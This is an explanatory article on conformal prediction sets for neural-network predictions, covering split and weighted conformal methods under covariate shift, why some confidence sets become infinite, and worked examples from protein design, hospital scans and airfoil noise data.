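# Distribution-free confidence sets for neural-network predictions under covariate shift, and why some are infinite

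## What a coverage guarantee promises and how split conformal prediction gives one

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that turn a model's prediction into a set of values that contains the true answer with a probability the user picks in advance, such as 90%. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace the earliest versions to papers that Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their co-authors published in 1998 and 1999. Statisticians call the methods distribution-free because the guarantee holds whatever distribution the data come from. It also holds for any model, which makes the methods attractive for neural networks, whose errors are hard to analyse mathematically. The main condition is that the new input comes from the same source as the examples on which the user measured the model's errors. When it comes from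 a different source, the method needs a correction, and for some inputs the corrected set is the entire real line.

This matters in protein design. In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) describe an engineer who has a collection of protein sequences with laboratory measurements of a useful property, such as fluorescence. The engineer trains a model, say a neural network, to predict brightness from sequence, then searches for a new sequence with a higher predicted brightness than anything in the collection. Suppose the best measured protein has brightness 2.8 and the network predicts 3.2 for the new one. Making and testing the new protein costs money. Its sequence may be quite unlike the training sequences, so the network's accuracy on familiar sequences is weak evidence of its accuracy on this one.

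Evidence from weather forecasting on how neural networks perform outside their training range is mixed. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports a global test of three neural-network forecasting models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, on heat, cold and wind that broke the local records of 1979–2017. The models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, and their errors were larger when records were broken by wider margins. Newer models that output probabilities have done better. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026), the model WeatherNext2 beat a leading physics-based forecast on record-breaking extremes at 5,778 weather stations. Its advantage on the Brier score, a standard error measure for probability forecasts, was 10% at 72 hours ahead and 19% at 84 hours. A network's accuracy far from its training data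 therefore has to be measured case by case.

A common way to measure uncertainty is to train several networks and see how much they disagree. Such ensembles come with no formal guarantee, as Fannjiang and colleagues point out, and neither do uncertainty estimates that a network learns to output. Conformal prediction can start from any of these estimates and add a coverage guarantee.

### The method, step by step

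The label of an input is the quantity to predict, here the brightness of a protein. A confidence set (many papers say "prediction set") is the set of values that a method returns for a new input as plausible values of its label. The user chooses a miscoverage level α, the share of misses to allow, so that α = 0.1 asks for 90% coverage. With C(x) for the set at input x, the requirement is

P( Y_test ∈ C(X_test) ) ≥ 1 − α.

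This property is called marginal coverage because the probability is an average over everything random: the test input, its label, and the data used to build the set.

Split conformal prediction, which Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002, is the simplest way to get it and the one most people use.

1. Divide the labelled data at random into two parts, and train the network μ on the first part only.
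2. Call the second part the calibration data. It holds m examples. For each one compute a score, a number that measures how badly the label fits the prediction. The usual score is the absolute error |y − μ(x)|.
3. Sort the m scores from smallest to largest and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Call this value q.
4. For a new input x, return every label whose score is at most q. With absolute errors, that is the interval from μ(x) − q to μ(x) + q.

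Suppose the engineer kept back 19 measured proteins and the network's errors on them, in order, are 0.02, 0.05, 0.07, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.21, 0.24, 0.28, 0.31, 0.35, 0.40, 0.44, 0.52, 0.60, 0.71, 0.85 and 1.30. With α = 0.1, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 0.85. For a prediction of 3.2 the confidence set runs from 2.35 to 4.05. The best protein in the collection, at 2.8, lies inside that range, so at this level the engineer cannot rule out that the new protein is worse than what is already on the shelf. (That reading assumes the new protein comes from the same source as the 19, which for a designed protein is doubtful.)

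The m + 1 in step 3 matters in small samples. With 10 calibration errors, the plain 90% point is the 9th smallest, and an interval of that half-length has coverage of only 9/11, about 82%. The formula gives the 10th smallest instead, for coverage of 10/11, about 91%. With 8 errors, the formula gives a rank of 9, but there is no 9th error, so q is infinite by convention and the set is the whole real line. At α = 0.1, a finite set requires at least 9 calibration examples.

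### Why the coverage holds

The proof is a counting argument about how the 19 calibration errors rank alongside a twentieth, the network's still unknown error on the test input. If the test example comes from the same source as the calibration examples, only its hidden label distinguishes it from them. Its error is therefore equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, so each rank has probability 1/20, leaving ties aside for now.

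The interval contains the true label exactly when the test error is at most q, the 18th smallest of the 19 calibration errors. This happens when the test error is among the 18 smallest of all twenty errors, because at most 17 calibration errors are then below it. If the test error is one of the two largest, at least 18 calibration errors are below it and the interval misses the label. The probability of coverage is therefore 18/20, or exactly 90%.

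For general m and α the same count gives k/(m + 1). Since k is (m + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, and rounding up adds less than 1,

1 − α ≤ P( Y_test ∈ C(X_test) ) < 1 − α + 1/(m + 1).

With 20 calibration errors, k is 19 and coverage is 19/21, or 90.5%. With 1,000, coverage is 901/1,001, or about 90.01%. The lower bound is due to Vovk and colleagues, and Lei and colleagues added the upper bound in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016). The lower bound still holds when errors tie, because a tie at the threshold can only add the true label to the set. The upper bound can fail. If every error were the same size, the interval would always contain the label. Absolute errors on a continuous measurement rarely tie, though.

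*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) presents the same procedure as a statistical test of each candidate label, which is useful for checking individual labels. The user counts the calibration errors at least as large as the candidate's error, adds 1, divides by m + 1, and keeps the candidate if the result exceeds α. In the example, a brightness of 4.0 would mean an error of 0.8. Two calibration errors are at least that large, so the result is 3/20 = 0.15 and 4.0 stays in the set. A brightness of 4.2 would mean an error of 1.0. Only one calibration error is at least that large, so the result is 2/20 = 0.10, which does not exceed α, and 4.2 is excluded.

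The proof uses exchangeability only to show that all ranks are equally likely, each with probability 1/(m + 1), and everything after that is arithmetic. A collection of random examples is exchangeable if reordering the examples does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Draws without replacement from a finite pool are also exchangeable, even though they are not independent, because each draw changes what remains.

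Two mistakes can break the guarantee. The first is computing the errors on the training data. A neural network usually fits its training examples more closely than new ones, so the test error would tend to rank near the top and the set would miss the true label too often. This is why the data are split. (Full conformal prediction avoids splitting by retraining the model for every candidate label with the test example included, which takes a lot of computation for a neural network.) The second is training two networks, measuring both on the calibration data, and keeping the one with the smaller errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues set this case as an exercise. The guarantee no longer holds because the choice favours the network that happened to do well on the calibration examples, while the test example plays no part in it. Choosing the network on a separate batch of data solves the problem.

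### What the network's quality changes

The proof does not depend on how accurate μ is. If a network outputs zero for every protein, its errors are the sizes of the labels, so q is large and the interval is long enough to hold about 90% of all brightness values. Coverage is still at least 90%. A better network has smaller errors, a smaller q and a shorter interval at the same coverage. A report of "90% coverage" is therefore no evidence that a network is accurate, and someone comparing two networks should look at the lengths of their sets.

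With absolute errors, every set also has the same length, for a close relative of a known protein and for a strange one alike. A scaled score changes that:

score = |y − μ(x)| / u(x),

where u(x) is any positive number meant to be large when the network is uncertain. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, list several candidates, among them the spread of predictions across an ensemble, the spread when parts of the network switch off at random, and the output of a second model trained to predict the size of the first one's errors. The steps stay the same, and the set becomes μ(x) ± q·u(x). If q comes out at 2.1, a protein on which the ensemble members differ by 0.2 gets ±0.42, and one on which they differ by 0.9 gets ±1.89. Here q acts as a correction factor. It stretches the ensemble's spread if the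 spread is too small on the calibration data and shrinks it if it is too large.

The guarantee holds for any u that the user chooses without looking at the calibration data, even a useless one. But with a bad u, the lengths of the sets vary for no good reason, and a short set no longer indicates an easy input. Where possible, Angelopoulos and Bates prefer to start from quantile regression, in which the network is trained to output a lower and an upper limit directly. The calibration data are then used to move both limits outward or inward by the same amount. They prefer this approach because a standard deviation need not have a fixed relation to the 5% and 95% points of the label's distribution, which a 90% interval has to approximate.

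### What the guarantee leaves out

Marginal coverage is an average over inputs, and an average can hide a great deal. Suppose 90% of the proteins are close variants of known ones and 10% are distant. A method whose sets always contain the label for close variants and never for distant ones has 90% marginal coverage. An engineer who cares only about distant variants would get nothing from it. The stronger property, per-input coverage, requires

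P( Y_test ∈ C(x) | X_test = x ) ≥ 1 − α

at every single input x. Split conformal prediction does not provide this. For continuous inputs no method can without further assumptions, except with sets too large to be of use, as *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) recounts. What a user can have is coverage within groups fixed in advance, by running the calibration separately in each one. Every group then needs enough calibration examples of its own, at least 9 for a finite set at α = 0.1, and a group is still an average over its members.

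The average also runs over calibration samples. In practice there is only one sample, and q stays the same for every later prediction. If the engineer held out 19 unusually easy proteins, q would be too small, and the sets would miss more than 10% of the time for as long as the engineer used them. With unusually hard proteins, q would be too large and the sets would miss less often. The theorem guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α on average over all possible calibration samples, but not for the particular sample the engineer has.

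### When the inputs change

Both limits apply even when the test input comes from the same source as the calibration data. The designed protein comes from a different source, since it was found by searching for high predicted brightness, while the calibration proteins came from whatever process filled the collection.

The mildest form of such a change is covariate shift ("covariate" is a statistician's word for an input variable). The distribution of inputs differs between calibration and test, but the distribution of the label given the input stays the same. For proteins the second half is plausible: how brightly a given sequence fluoresces is a fact of nature and does not depend on why someone chose to make it. The likelihood ratio measures the size of the shift at each input,

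w(x) = f_test(x) / f_cal(x),

where f_test and f_cal are the probability densities of inputs at test and at calibration, or plain probabilities if the inputs fall into categories. A value of 1 means that x is as common at test as it was in calibration. A value of 50 means that it is fifty times as common, so the calibration data contain few examples like it relative to how often it will turn up.

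Angelopoulos and Bates give an example. A hospital uses a network to read MRI scans and calibrates it on data from 50% infants and 50% adults, but its later patients are 5% infants and 95% adults. If only the proportions of the two age groups have changed, w is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for an infant and 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 for an adult.

Suppose that adults are harder to predict, and that the sets miss 2% of infants and 18% of adults. The average miss rate on the calibration mix is 10%, as intended. On the real patients it is 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 18% = 17.2%, so a nominal 90% set has coverage of about 83%. If infants were the hard group, with the same two rates swapped, the miss rate would fall to 2.8% and the sets would be longer than necessary. Coverage falls if the shift makes hard inputs more common and rises if it makes them less common, and a user without labels from the new population may not know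 which has happened.

The proof fails at the step about ranks. The test error comes from a population with more adults, where large errors are more common, so it is more likely to rank 19th or 20th out of twenty than 1st or 2nd. The calibration and test examples are no longer exchangeable, so the count of 18 in 20 is no longer justified.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, measured the loss of coverage on 1,503 recordings of the noise that aircraft wing sections make in a wind tunnel. They fitted a linear regression to a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter and tested on the rest. They then resampled the test set to make certain values of two of the five input variables more common, without changing the relation between inputs and noise. Over 5,000 random splits, sets with a nominal coverage of 90% covered an average of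 90.2% of the ordinary test data and 82.2% of the shifted data. The rank argument fails in the same way for any model, including a neural network.

Scaled scores alone do not fix this. An ensemble's spread may well grow on unfamiliar inputs, which helps, but the factor q that converts spread into a margin of error still comes from the calibration inputs. If the spread understates the error more on distant proteins than on close ones, the sets for distant proteins will be too short. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues propose weighting each calibration error in proportion to the likelihood ratio w(x) before picking the threshold.

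## Weighting the calibration errors to restore coverage

Suppose the hospital has 100 calibration scans, 50 from infants and 50 from adults. If each error has a weight equal to its likelihood ratio, 0.1 for an infant and 1.9 for an adult, the infants' errors have a total weight of 5 and the adults' errors 95. The weighted errors then have the same mix of ages as the later patients, so a threshold that covers 90% of the total weight should cover about 90% of those patients.

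Tibshirani and colleagues turned this idea into weighted split conformal prediction, which has a coverage guarantee at any sample size. The user trains the network and computes the m calibration errors as before. For a new input x, calibration example i and the test input then receive the shares

p_i(x) = w(X_i) / ( w(X_1) + … + w(X_m) + w(x) )

p_test(x) = w(x) / ( w(X_1) + … + w(X_m) + w(x) ).

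The m + 1 shares add up to 1. The rest of the procedure is as follows.

1. Place each calibration share at the size of its error, and place the test share at +∞, above every possible error.
2. Starting from the smallest error, add up the shares until the running total reaches 1 − α. The error at which this happens is the threshold q(x), the (1 − α)-quantile of the weighted distribution. If the calibration shares never add up to 1 − α, the threshold is infinite.
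3. Return every label whose score is at most q(x), as before.

The threshold depends on x only through w(x), whereas ordinary split conformal prediction uses one threshold for all inputs. A larger w(x) leaves less of the total weight for the calibration errors, so the running total of their weights grows more slowly and the threshold rises or stays the same. The extra computation is small because the user sorts the errors and adds up their likelihood ratios once, and only w(x) changes between test inputs. The method works the same way with scaled scores as with absolute errors.

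### A worked example

Suppose the protein engineer has nine calibration proteins, with errors of 1 to 9, and sets α = 0.2. The five smallest errors belong to close variants of known proteins, which the network predicts well. Such variants are rare among the new designs, so each has a likelihood ratio of 0.25. The four larger errors belong to more distant proteins, with ratios of 1, 1, 2 and 4. The test protein has a ratio of 0.75, so the ten ratios add up to 10.

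| Error | Likelihood ratio | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.25 each | 0.025 each | 0.125 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.225 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.525 |
| 9 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.925 |
| +∞ (test protein) | 0.75 | 0.075 | 1 |

Without weights, the threshold is the 8th smallest error, since 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the set is the prediction plus or minus 8. With weights, the running total of the weights is only 0.525 at error 8 and passes 0.8 at error 9, so the set is the prediction plus or minus 9.

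Weighting can also shorten a set. If the nine ratios were reversed, with 4 for the smallest error and 0.25 for the five largest, the running total would reach 0.8 at error 4. The new designs would then mostly resemble proteins that the network predicts well, and the unweighted interval would be twice as long as necessary.

### Why the test input needs a share

The test example gets a share even though its error is unknown, because the argument involves comparing the errors of all m + 1 examples, including the test example. This is also why m + 1 appears in the unweighted formula. If all the likelihood ratios are equal, every share is 1/(m + 1), and the running total after k errors is k/(m + 1). The total first reaches 1 − α at k = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉, which is the ordinary rule.

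Without the test share, the coverage guarantee fails, just as it does in the unweighted case without the extra 1. Pournaderi (2026) proves in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* that the difference in coverage with and without the test share shrinks faster than 1/√m if the average of w(x)² over the calibration distribution is finite. But even when m is large, a test input with a high likelihood ratio can have a large share, and leaving it out can greatly change the threshold for that input. In the example above, the threshold for 95% coverage is 9 without the test share and infinite with it, because the calibration shares then add up to only 0.925.

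The user needs to know w only up to a constant factor, because multiplying every likelihood ratio by the same number multiplies the numerator and denominator of each share by that number and leaves the share unchanged. In the hospital, weights of 1 for infants and 19 for adults give the same shares as 0.1 and 1.9. This helps in practice because many ways of obtaining w produce the right proportions but not the right overall scale. The factor must be the same for the calibration inputs and the test input. A user who rescales the calibration weights to average 1 but doesn't rescale w(x) will get the wrong test share.

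### The proof

Suppose the engineer sees the m calibration examples and the test example, label included, in shuffled order, without knowing which one is the test example. Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, call this unordered collection the "bag" of data. Without any shift, each example is equally likely to be the test example. Under covariate shift, an example with a high likelihood ratio is more likely to be the test example, because inputs like it are more common at test time than in calibration.

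To find the exact chances, write the examples as (x_1, y_1), …, (x_{m+1}, y_{m+1}), and let g(y | x) be the density of the label given the input. If example j is the test example, its input has density f_test and all the other inputs have density f_cal. The joint density of the whole collection is then

f_test(x_j) g(y_j | x_j) × (product of f_cal(x_i) g(y_i | x_i) over all i other than j).

Since f_test(x_j) = w(x_j) f_cal(x_j), this equals

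w(x_j) × (product of f_cal(x_i) g(y_i | x_i) over all m + 1 examples).

The product is now the same whichever example is the test example, so only the factor w(x_j) distinguishes the candidates. Given the bag, the probability that example j is the test example is therefore

w(x_j) / ( w(x_1) + … + w(x_{m+1}) ).

These probabilities are the shares. This step of the proof uses the assumption that the relation between inputs and labels has not changed. If the label density g differed between calibration and test, it would not cancel, and the weights would have to include the ratio of the two label densities.

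The rest of the proof resembles the unweighted one. Given the bag, the test error is example j's error with probability equal to that example's share. Let q* be the smallest error at which the running total of shares reaches 1 − α, with all m + 1 errors at their true values. By the definition of q*, the test error is at most q* with probability at least 1 − α. This holds for every bag, so it also holds on average over bags.

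The user cannot compute q*, because it depends on the unknown test error, so the procedure puts the test share at +∞ instead. Moving a share upward can raise the threshold but never lower it, so q(x) is at least q*. It therefore covers every test error that q* covers, and coverage is at least 1 − α. If the test error is above q*, its share already lies above the threshold, so moving it to +∞ leaves the threshold unchanged, and q(x) does not cover the error either. The interval built from q(x) therefore contains the true label exactly when the one built from q* would.

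The weighted method has no general counterpart to the upper bound 1 − α + 1/(m + 1). As Tibshirani and colleagues point out, the running total can overshoot 1 − α by as much as one example's share. That share is 1/(m + 1) without weights but can be very large with them. In the worked example, the total jumps from 0.525 to 0.925 at error 9, so no threshold gives a total close to 0.8, and the set is more conservative than the user asked for.

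Tibshirani and colleagues prove the result for a wider class of data, which they call weighted exchangeable. The joint density of the examples z_1, …, z_{m+1} must have the form

w_1(z_1) × … × w_{m+1}(z_{m+1}) × h(z_1, …, z_{m+1}),

where h has the same value for every ordering of the examples. Ordinary exchangeability is the case in which every w_i equals 1. In covariate shift, w_1 to w_m equal 1 and w_{m+1} is the likelihood ratio of the test input. The definition allows examples that depend on one another, as ordinary exchangeability does. In general, though, computing the shares means summing over every possible ordering, and twenty examples already have about 2.4 × 10^18 orderings. Covariate shift avoids this because the weight of an ordering depends only on which example comes last, and the sums reduce to the simple shares above.

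### What the guarantee requires

The likelihood ratio has f_cal(x) in its denominator, so f_cal must be positive wherever f_test is, a condition called absolute continuity. A hospital that calibrates only on adults and then admits infants breaks this condition, and no weighting of the adult errors can make up for the missing infants. If the calibration data includes infants but the later patients are all adults, the condition still holds, and the infants drop out of the calculation because their likelihood ratio is 0.

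The proof does not require the likelihood ratio w to be bounded. For example, suppose an input is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean shifts from 0 in calibration to δ at test. Then w(x) = exp(δx − δ²/2), which grows without limit as x moves in the direction of the shift. The coverage guarantee still holds for every δ, but large shifts leave few useful calibration examples and make infinite sets common.

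The guarantee also still holds only on average, now over the test population that w describes. If the hospital's mix of patients changes again, the sets need new weights.

### The airfoil experiment

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the weights on the same 1,503 wind-tunnel recordings they had used to measure the loss of coverage under shift. The data come from *Airfoil Self-Noise* (Brooks, Pope and Marcolini, 1989), and the label is a sound pressure level in decibels. The five inputs are the frequency of the sound, the angle of the wing section to the airflow, the section's length from front to back, the air speed, and a measure of the thickness of the slow-moving layer of air on one side of the section. Tibshirani and colleagues took logarithms of the frequency and the thickness.

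They created the shift by drawing test recordings with replacement, with probabilities proportional to

w(x) = exp(−x_1 + x_5),

where x_1 is the log frequency and x_5 the log thickness. Statisticians call this an exponential tilt. Lowering x_1 by 1, or raising x_5 by 1, makes a recording about 2.7 times as likely to appear in the shifted test set. The variability of the noise level differs across these two inputs, which is why a shift in them could be expected to affect coverage. The linear regression and the division of the data were the same as before, with about 376 recordings for calibration.

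The average coverage over 5,000 random splits, at a nominal 90%, was as follows.

| Test data | Weights | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | None | 90.2% |
| Shifted | None | 82.2% |
| Shifted | True likelihood ratio | 90.8% |
| Shifted | Estimated by logistic regression | 91.0% |
| Shifted | Estimated by random forest | 91.0% |

The result with the true weights is expected from the theorem, because the experimenters built the shift themselves and knew w exactly up to a constant. The results with estimated weights are more informative, since a user rarely knows w. Tibshirani and colleagues estimated it by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from shifted test inputs. Conditions were favourable, because there were only five input variables and the logarithm of the true ratio was linear in them, as logistic regression assumes. The random forest, which does not assume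 this form, matched logistic regression on average coverage, but its sets varied more in length and were sometimes much longer. These experiments do not test the weights on the high-dimensional inputs that neural networks usually take.

Coverage also varied more from split to split for the weighted method on shifted data than for ordinary conformal prediction on unshifted data. Tibshirani and colleagues suspected that the weights reduced the amount of useful calibration data. For each split, they used the formula in the next subsection to calculate the effective sample size, which is the number of unweighted examples that would be as informative as the weighted ones. They then kept only that many calibration examples, chosen at random, and ran ordinary conformal prediction on the unshifted test data. The spread of coverage over the 5,000 splits was almost the same as for the weighted method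 on shifted data. They concluded that the smaller effective sample size explained all the extra spread.

The weighted sets were longer than unweighted sets with the same effective sample size because the regression was trained on unshifted recordings and fitted the shifted ones less well. Weighting the calibration errors corrects the margin around a prediction but does not change the prediction. A user who wants shorter sets could also adapt the model to the new inputs. Tibshirani and colleagues chose not to do this, for simplicity.

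### The effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of unweighted calibration examples that would give about the same precision as the weighted ones. The usual formula is

effective sample size = ( w(X_1) + … + w(X_m) )² / ( w(X_1)² + … + w(X_m)² ).

The formula for the effective sample size comes from comparing the variances of two averages. The weighted method in effect estimates the proportion of test errors below a given threshold, using a weighted average of zeros and ones. If m independent values have the same variance v, an average with fixed weights p_1, …, p_m that sum to 1 has variance v(p_1² + … + p_m²). A plain average of n such values has variance v/n. The two variances are equal when n = 1/(p_1² + … + p_m²), and substituting p_i = w(X_i) / ( w(X_1) + … + w(X_m) ) gives the formula.

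With equal weights the formula gives m. For the hospital's 100 scans it gives 100²/181, or about 55. For the nine proteins it gives 9.25²/22.3, or about 3.8, because the protein with error 9 has 43% of the total calibration weight.

The calculation treats the weights as fixed and all the variances as equal, and neither assumption is quite true. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the formula to a 1992 technical report by Kong and list the approximations behind it. They argue that the result can hardly be considered even a reasonable approximation of the quantity it is supposed to measure. Two of their objections are that the formula never gives less than 1, even when the weighted average has infinite variance and is useless, and that it depends only on the weights, not on the quantity being averaged.

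Weighted conformal prediction averages indicators of whether each error falls below the threshold. Pournaderi derives the large-sample variance of this average. It matches the rule of thumb when, in the test population, the likelihood ratio is uncorrelated with whether the set misses the label. If the misses occur mainly on inputs with high ratios, the variance is larger and the calibration data are less informative than the rule of thumb implies. For designed proteins, this second case is more likely, because the designs least like the calibration data are probably also the hardest to predict.

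The formula can also miss a severe shift, because it uses only the inputs in the calibration sample. Suppose infants are 1 in 1,000 of the population from which the hospital took its calibration scans, but half of its later patients. A sample of 100 scans has a 90% chance of containing no infants. In that case all 100 weights are equal and the effective sample size is 100, so a user who looked only at that number would not detect the shift. The weighted method still maintains coverage for infants, because it gives them infinite sets. Their likelihood ratio is 500, against about 0.5 for adults, so each infant who arrives has a test share of about 0.91, which is above α = 0.1.

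When the user knows both distributions, a population version of the formula avoids this problem. It divides m by the average of w(x)² over the calibration distribution, with w scaled to average 1. In the example with rare infants that average is about 250, so 100 scans are worth about 0.4 of an example. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) uses this version to show how quickly the effective number of examples falls as the shift grows. When the mean of the normal distribution moves by δ standard deviations, the average of w(x)² is exp(δ²). A thousand calibration examples are then worth about 368 when δ is 1, about 18 when δ is 2, and about 2 when δ is 2.5. If several inputs shift independently, their averages multiply, so when five inputs each move by one standard deviation, the thousand examples are worth about 7.

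Weighting reduces the effective sample size even when the shift has no effect on the errors. In one of Pournaderi's examples, there are two independent inputs, the label equals the first plus noise, and only the second shifts. A model that uses only the first input has the same error distribution before and after the shift, so ordinary conformal prediction would be valid with all the calibration data. Weighting by the likelihood ratio of both inputs reduces the effective sample size to a few examples when the shift is 2.5 standard deviations. A user who knows that an input is irrelevant can leave it out of both the model and the weights. But if the input does affect the label, leaving it out can make the relation between the remaining inputs and the label differ between calibration and test, in which case the guarantee no longer applies.

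## When the set becomes infinite, and why no method can always avoid it

In weighted split conformal prediction, the threshold is infinite if the calibration shares add up to less than 1 − α. Their sum is 1 − p_test(x), so the set is infinite (with absolute errors, the whole real line) exactly when

p_test(x) > α.

Write W for the sum of the likelihood ratios of the m calibration inputs, so that p_test(x) = w(x) / (W + w(x)). Solving the inequality for w(x) gives

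w(x) > α/(1 − α) × W.

At α = 0.1, the factor α/(1 − α) is 1/9, so a test input gets a finite set only if the total weight of the calibration examples is at least nine times its own. Without a shift, all examples have the same weight, and this requirement reduces to the usual minimum of nine calibration examples.

In the worked example with nine proteins, W is 9.25 and α is 0.2, so the factor is 1/4 and the limit is w(x) = 2.31. The test protein had a likelihood ratio of 0.75 and a set of ±9. A protein with a ratio of 3 would have a test share of 3/12.25, or 0.245, and its set would be the whole line. The threshold is 9, the largest calibration error, for any ratio up to 2.31, and infinite for any ratio just above that. A finite threshold is always one of the calibration errors, so a finite set never extends further from the prediction than the largest calibration error.

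The test share also determines the highest confidence at which the method can return a bounded set, 1 − p_test(x). For the protein with a ratio of 3, this limit is 75.5%, so its set at 75% confidence would be bounded, at ±9. In the hospital example with rare infants, each infant had a test share of about 0.91, so the limit is about 9%.

The condition doesn't depend on the labels or the network. A more accurate network shortens the finite sets, but the same test inputs still get infinite ones. Using scaled scores doesn't change which inputs these are either. A user who knows w can therefore identify them before measuring any labels.

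### How often it happens under a normal shift

Take again the normally distributed input with standard deviation 1 whose mean shifts from 0 to δ, so that w(x) = exp(δx − δ²/2). There are m = 1,000 calibration examples and α is 0.1. Because w averages 1 over the calibration distribution, W is about 1,000, and the limit is 1,000/9, or about 111. The likelihood ratio exceeds 111 when

x > 4.71/δ + δ/2,

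where 4.71 is the natural logarithm of 111. A test input equals δ plus a standard normal variable Z, so the share of infinite sets is the probability that Z exceeds 4.71/δ − δ/2.

| Shift δ | Inputs with infinite sets | Share of test inputs | Calibration examples needed to reduce the share to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x > 5.21 | 0.001% | about 150 |
| 2 | x > 3.36 | 9% | about 7,000 |
| 3 | x > 3.07 | 47% | about 870,000 |

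Whether the set is infinite depends on the size of the shift, δ, as well as the input's distance from the calibration data. At x = 4 the set is finite when δ is 1, because the ratio there is only 33, and infinite when δ is 2, because the ratio is 403. With no shift, even an input at x = 6 would get a finite set, because such inputs would be so rare that missing their labels every time would barely affect average coverage.

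The approximation W ≈ 1,000 gets worse as δ grows. The standard deviation of W is about 4% of its mean when δ is 1, 23% when δ is 2, and nearly three times the mean when δ is 3. When δ is 3, inputs above 3 contribute half of the mean of w, but a sample of 1,000 contains only 1.35 such inputs on average, and 26% of samples contain none. W is therefore usually well below 1,000, which lowers the limit and makes infinite sets more common, so the true share at δ = 3 is a few percentage points above 47%.

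A simulation in Pournaderi's paper on sketched calibration gives a rough check on the approximation. With 500 calibration examples, a 90% target and an average w(x)² of about 500, the confidence set was the whole real line for 38% of test inputs. A normal shift with the same average w(x)² has a δ of about 2.5, for which the approximation gives 36%.

### Inputs that cannot occur in the calibration data

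The coverage theorem that Tibshirani and colleagues proved in 2019 does not apply to inputs that could never have appeared in calibration, such as infants in a hospital that calibrated only on adults. As f_cal(x) shrinks towards zero, w(x) grows without limit and p_test(x) approaches 1, so returning the whole line is a natural way to extend the rule to these inputs. However, this is a convention the user adds and does not follow from the theorem.

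Suppose a share r of test inputs could not have occurred in calibration. With that convention, their sets always contain the label. For the other test inputs, the likelihood ratio is w(x)/(1 − r). The constant factor cancels when the weights are normalized, so the usual weights still give coverage of at least 1 − α. Overall coverage is then at least r + (1 − r)(1 − α). If 5% of patients are infants and α is 0.1, this lower bound is 90.5%.

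The opposite case, a likelihood ratio of 0, also needs a convention. *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (Li, 2026) returns every possible label for such inputs. These inputs never occur at test time, so the choice doesn't affect coverage or average length.

### A lower bound for every method

Any method that must work for every possible distribution of labels has to produce some infinite sets when many test inputs come from a region where it has no labelled examples.

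Suppose a test input falls in some region with probability q, and a labelled example falls there with probability ε. The method sees n independent labelled examples, counting any that it uses for training. It may know both input distributions exactly, and it may use randomness. If it has marginal coverage of at least 1 − α for every distribution of the label given the input, then it returns a set of infinite length with probability at least

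q(1 − ε)^n − α.

The proof spreads the labels in the region over an ever wider range.

1. Let E be the event that the test input falls in the region and none of the n labelled inputs does. Its probability is q(1 − ε)^n.
2. Let the labels in the region be uniformly distributed between −L and L. When E happens, the method has seen no label from the region, so L has no influence on the set that it returns.
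3. If the set has length ℓ, it contains a label drawn uniformly from that range with probability at most ℓ/(2L).
4. As L grows, this probability falls to zero for every finite ℓ. In the limit, when E happens, only sets of infinite length still contain the label.
5. The method misses at most a share α of labels overall. The probability that E happens and the set is infinite must therefore be at least q(1 − ε)^n − α.

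The bound also applies to the real labels, even if they are easy to predict. When E happens, the method has no way to distinguish whether labels in the region are easy to predict or spread over a huge range, so it returns the same sets in both cases.

Suppose that a quarter of the new designs come from a family that accounts for 1 in 10,000 proteins in the source of the labelled data. Then q is 0.25 and ε is 0.0001. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, the probability of E is 0.25 × 0.905 = 0.226. Subtracting α gives 0.126, so at least 12.6% of the sets are infinite.

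If the network needs no further labels and all 1,000 examples serve as calibration data, weighted split conformal prediction returns infinite sets about twice as often. The likelihood ratio is 2,500 in the rare family and 0.75 elsewhere. A design from the rare family gets a finite set only if at least nine calibration proteins belong to that family, and on average only 0.1 do. Almost all of the 25% of designs that come from the family therefore get the whole real line as their confidence set.

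### Where the gap between 12.6% and 25% comes from

The bound subtracts all of α because a method could use its whole allowance of misses on the rare family. The following method nearly does this. For designs outside the family, it returns the prediction plus or minus the largest calibration error, which misses about one label in 1,000. For designs in the family, it returns the whole line with probability 0.604 and the empty set otherwise. The total miss rate is just under 10%, and only 15.1% of the sets are infinite. Almost all of the difference from 12.6% comes from samples that contain a labelled member of the family, which the proof leaves out.

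An engineer would gain nothing from this method. It misses 40% of the family by design, and its sets for all other proteins are long enough to cover the largest of 1,000 errors.

Li proves a stronger bound that excludes such methods. It applies to methods that are valid for all weighted exchangeable data, including data in which the examples depend on one another. Weighted split conformal prediction has this wider validity, but the method with the empty sets does not. At a test input x, any method with this validity must include each possible label y with a probability of at least

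(1 − α) − αW/w(x),

averaged over the possible orders of the calibration examples. To prove this, Li considers the bag made up of the m calibration examples and the candidate (x, y). Validity for all weighted exchangeable data means that the method must cover at least a share 1 − α of the total weight in every bag, here W + w(x). The calibration examples can contribute at most W, even if the method covers every one of them when it takes the role of the test example. The candidate has to make up the rest. Dividing the shortfall by w(x) gives the formula.

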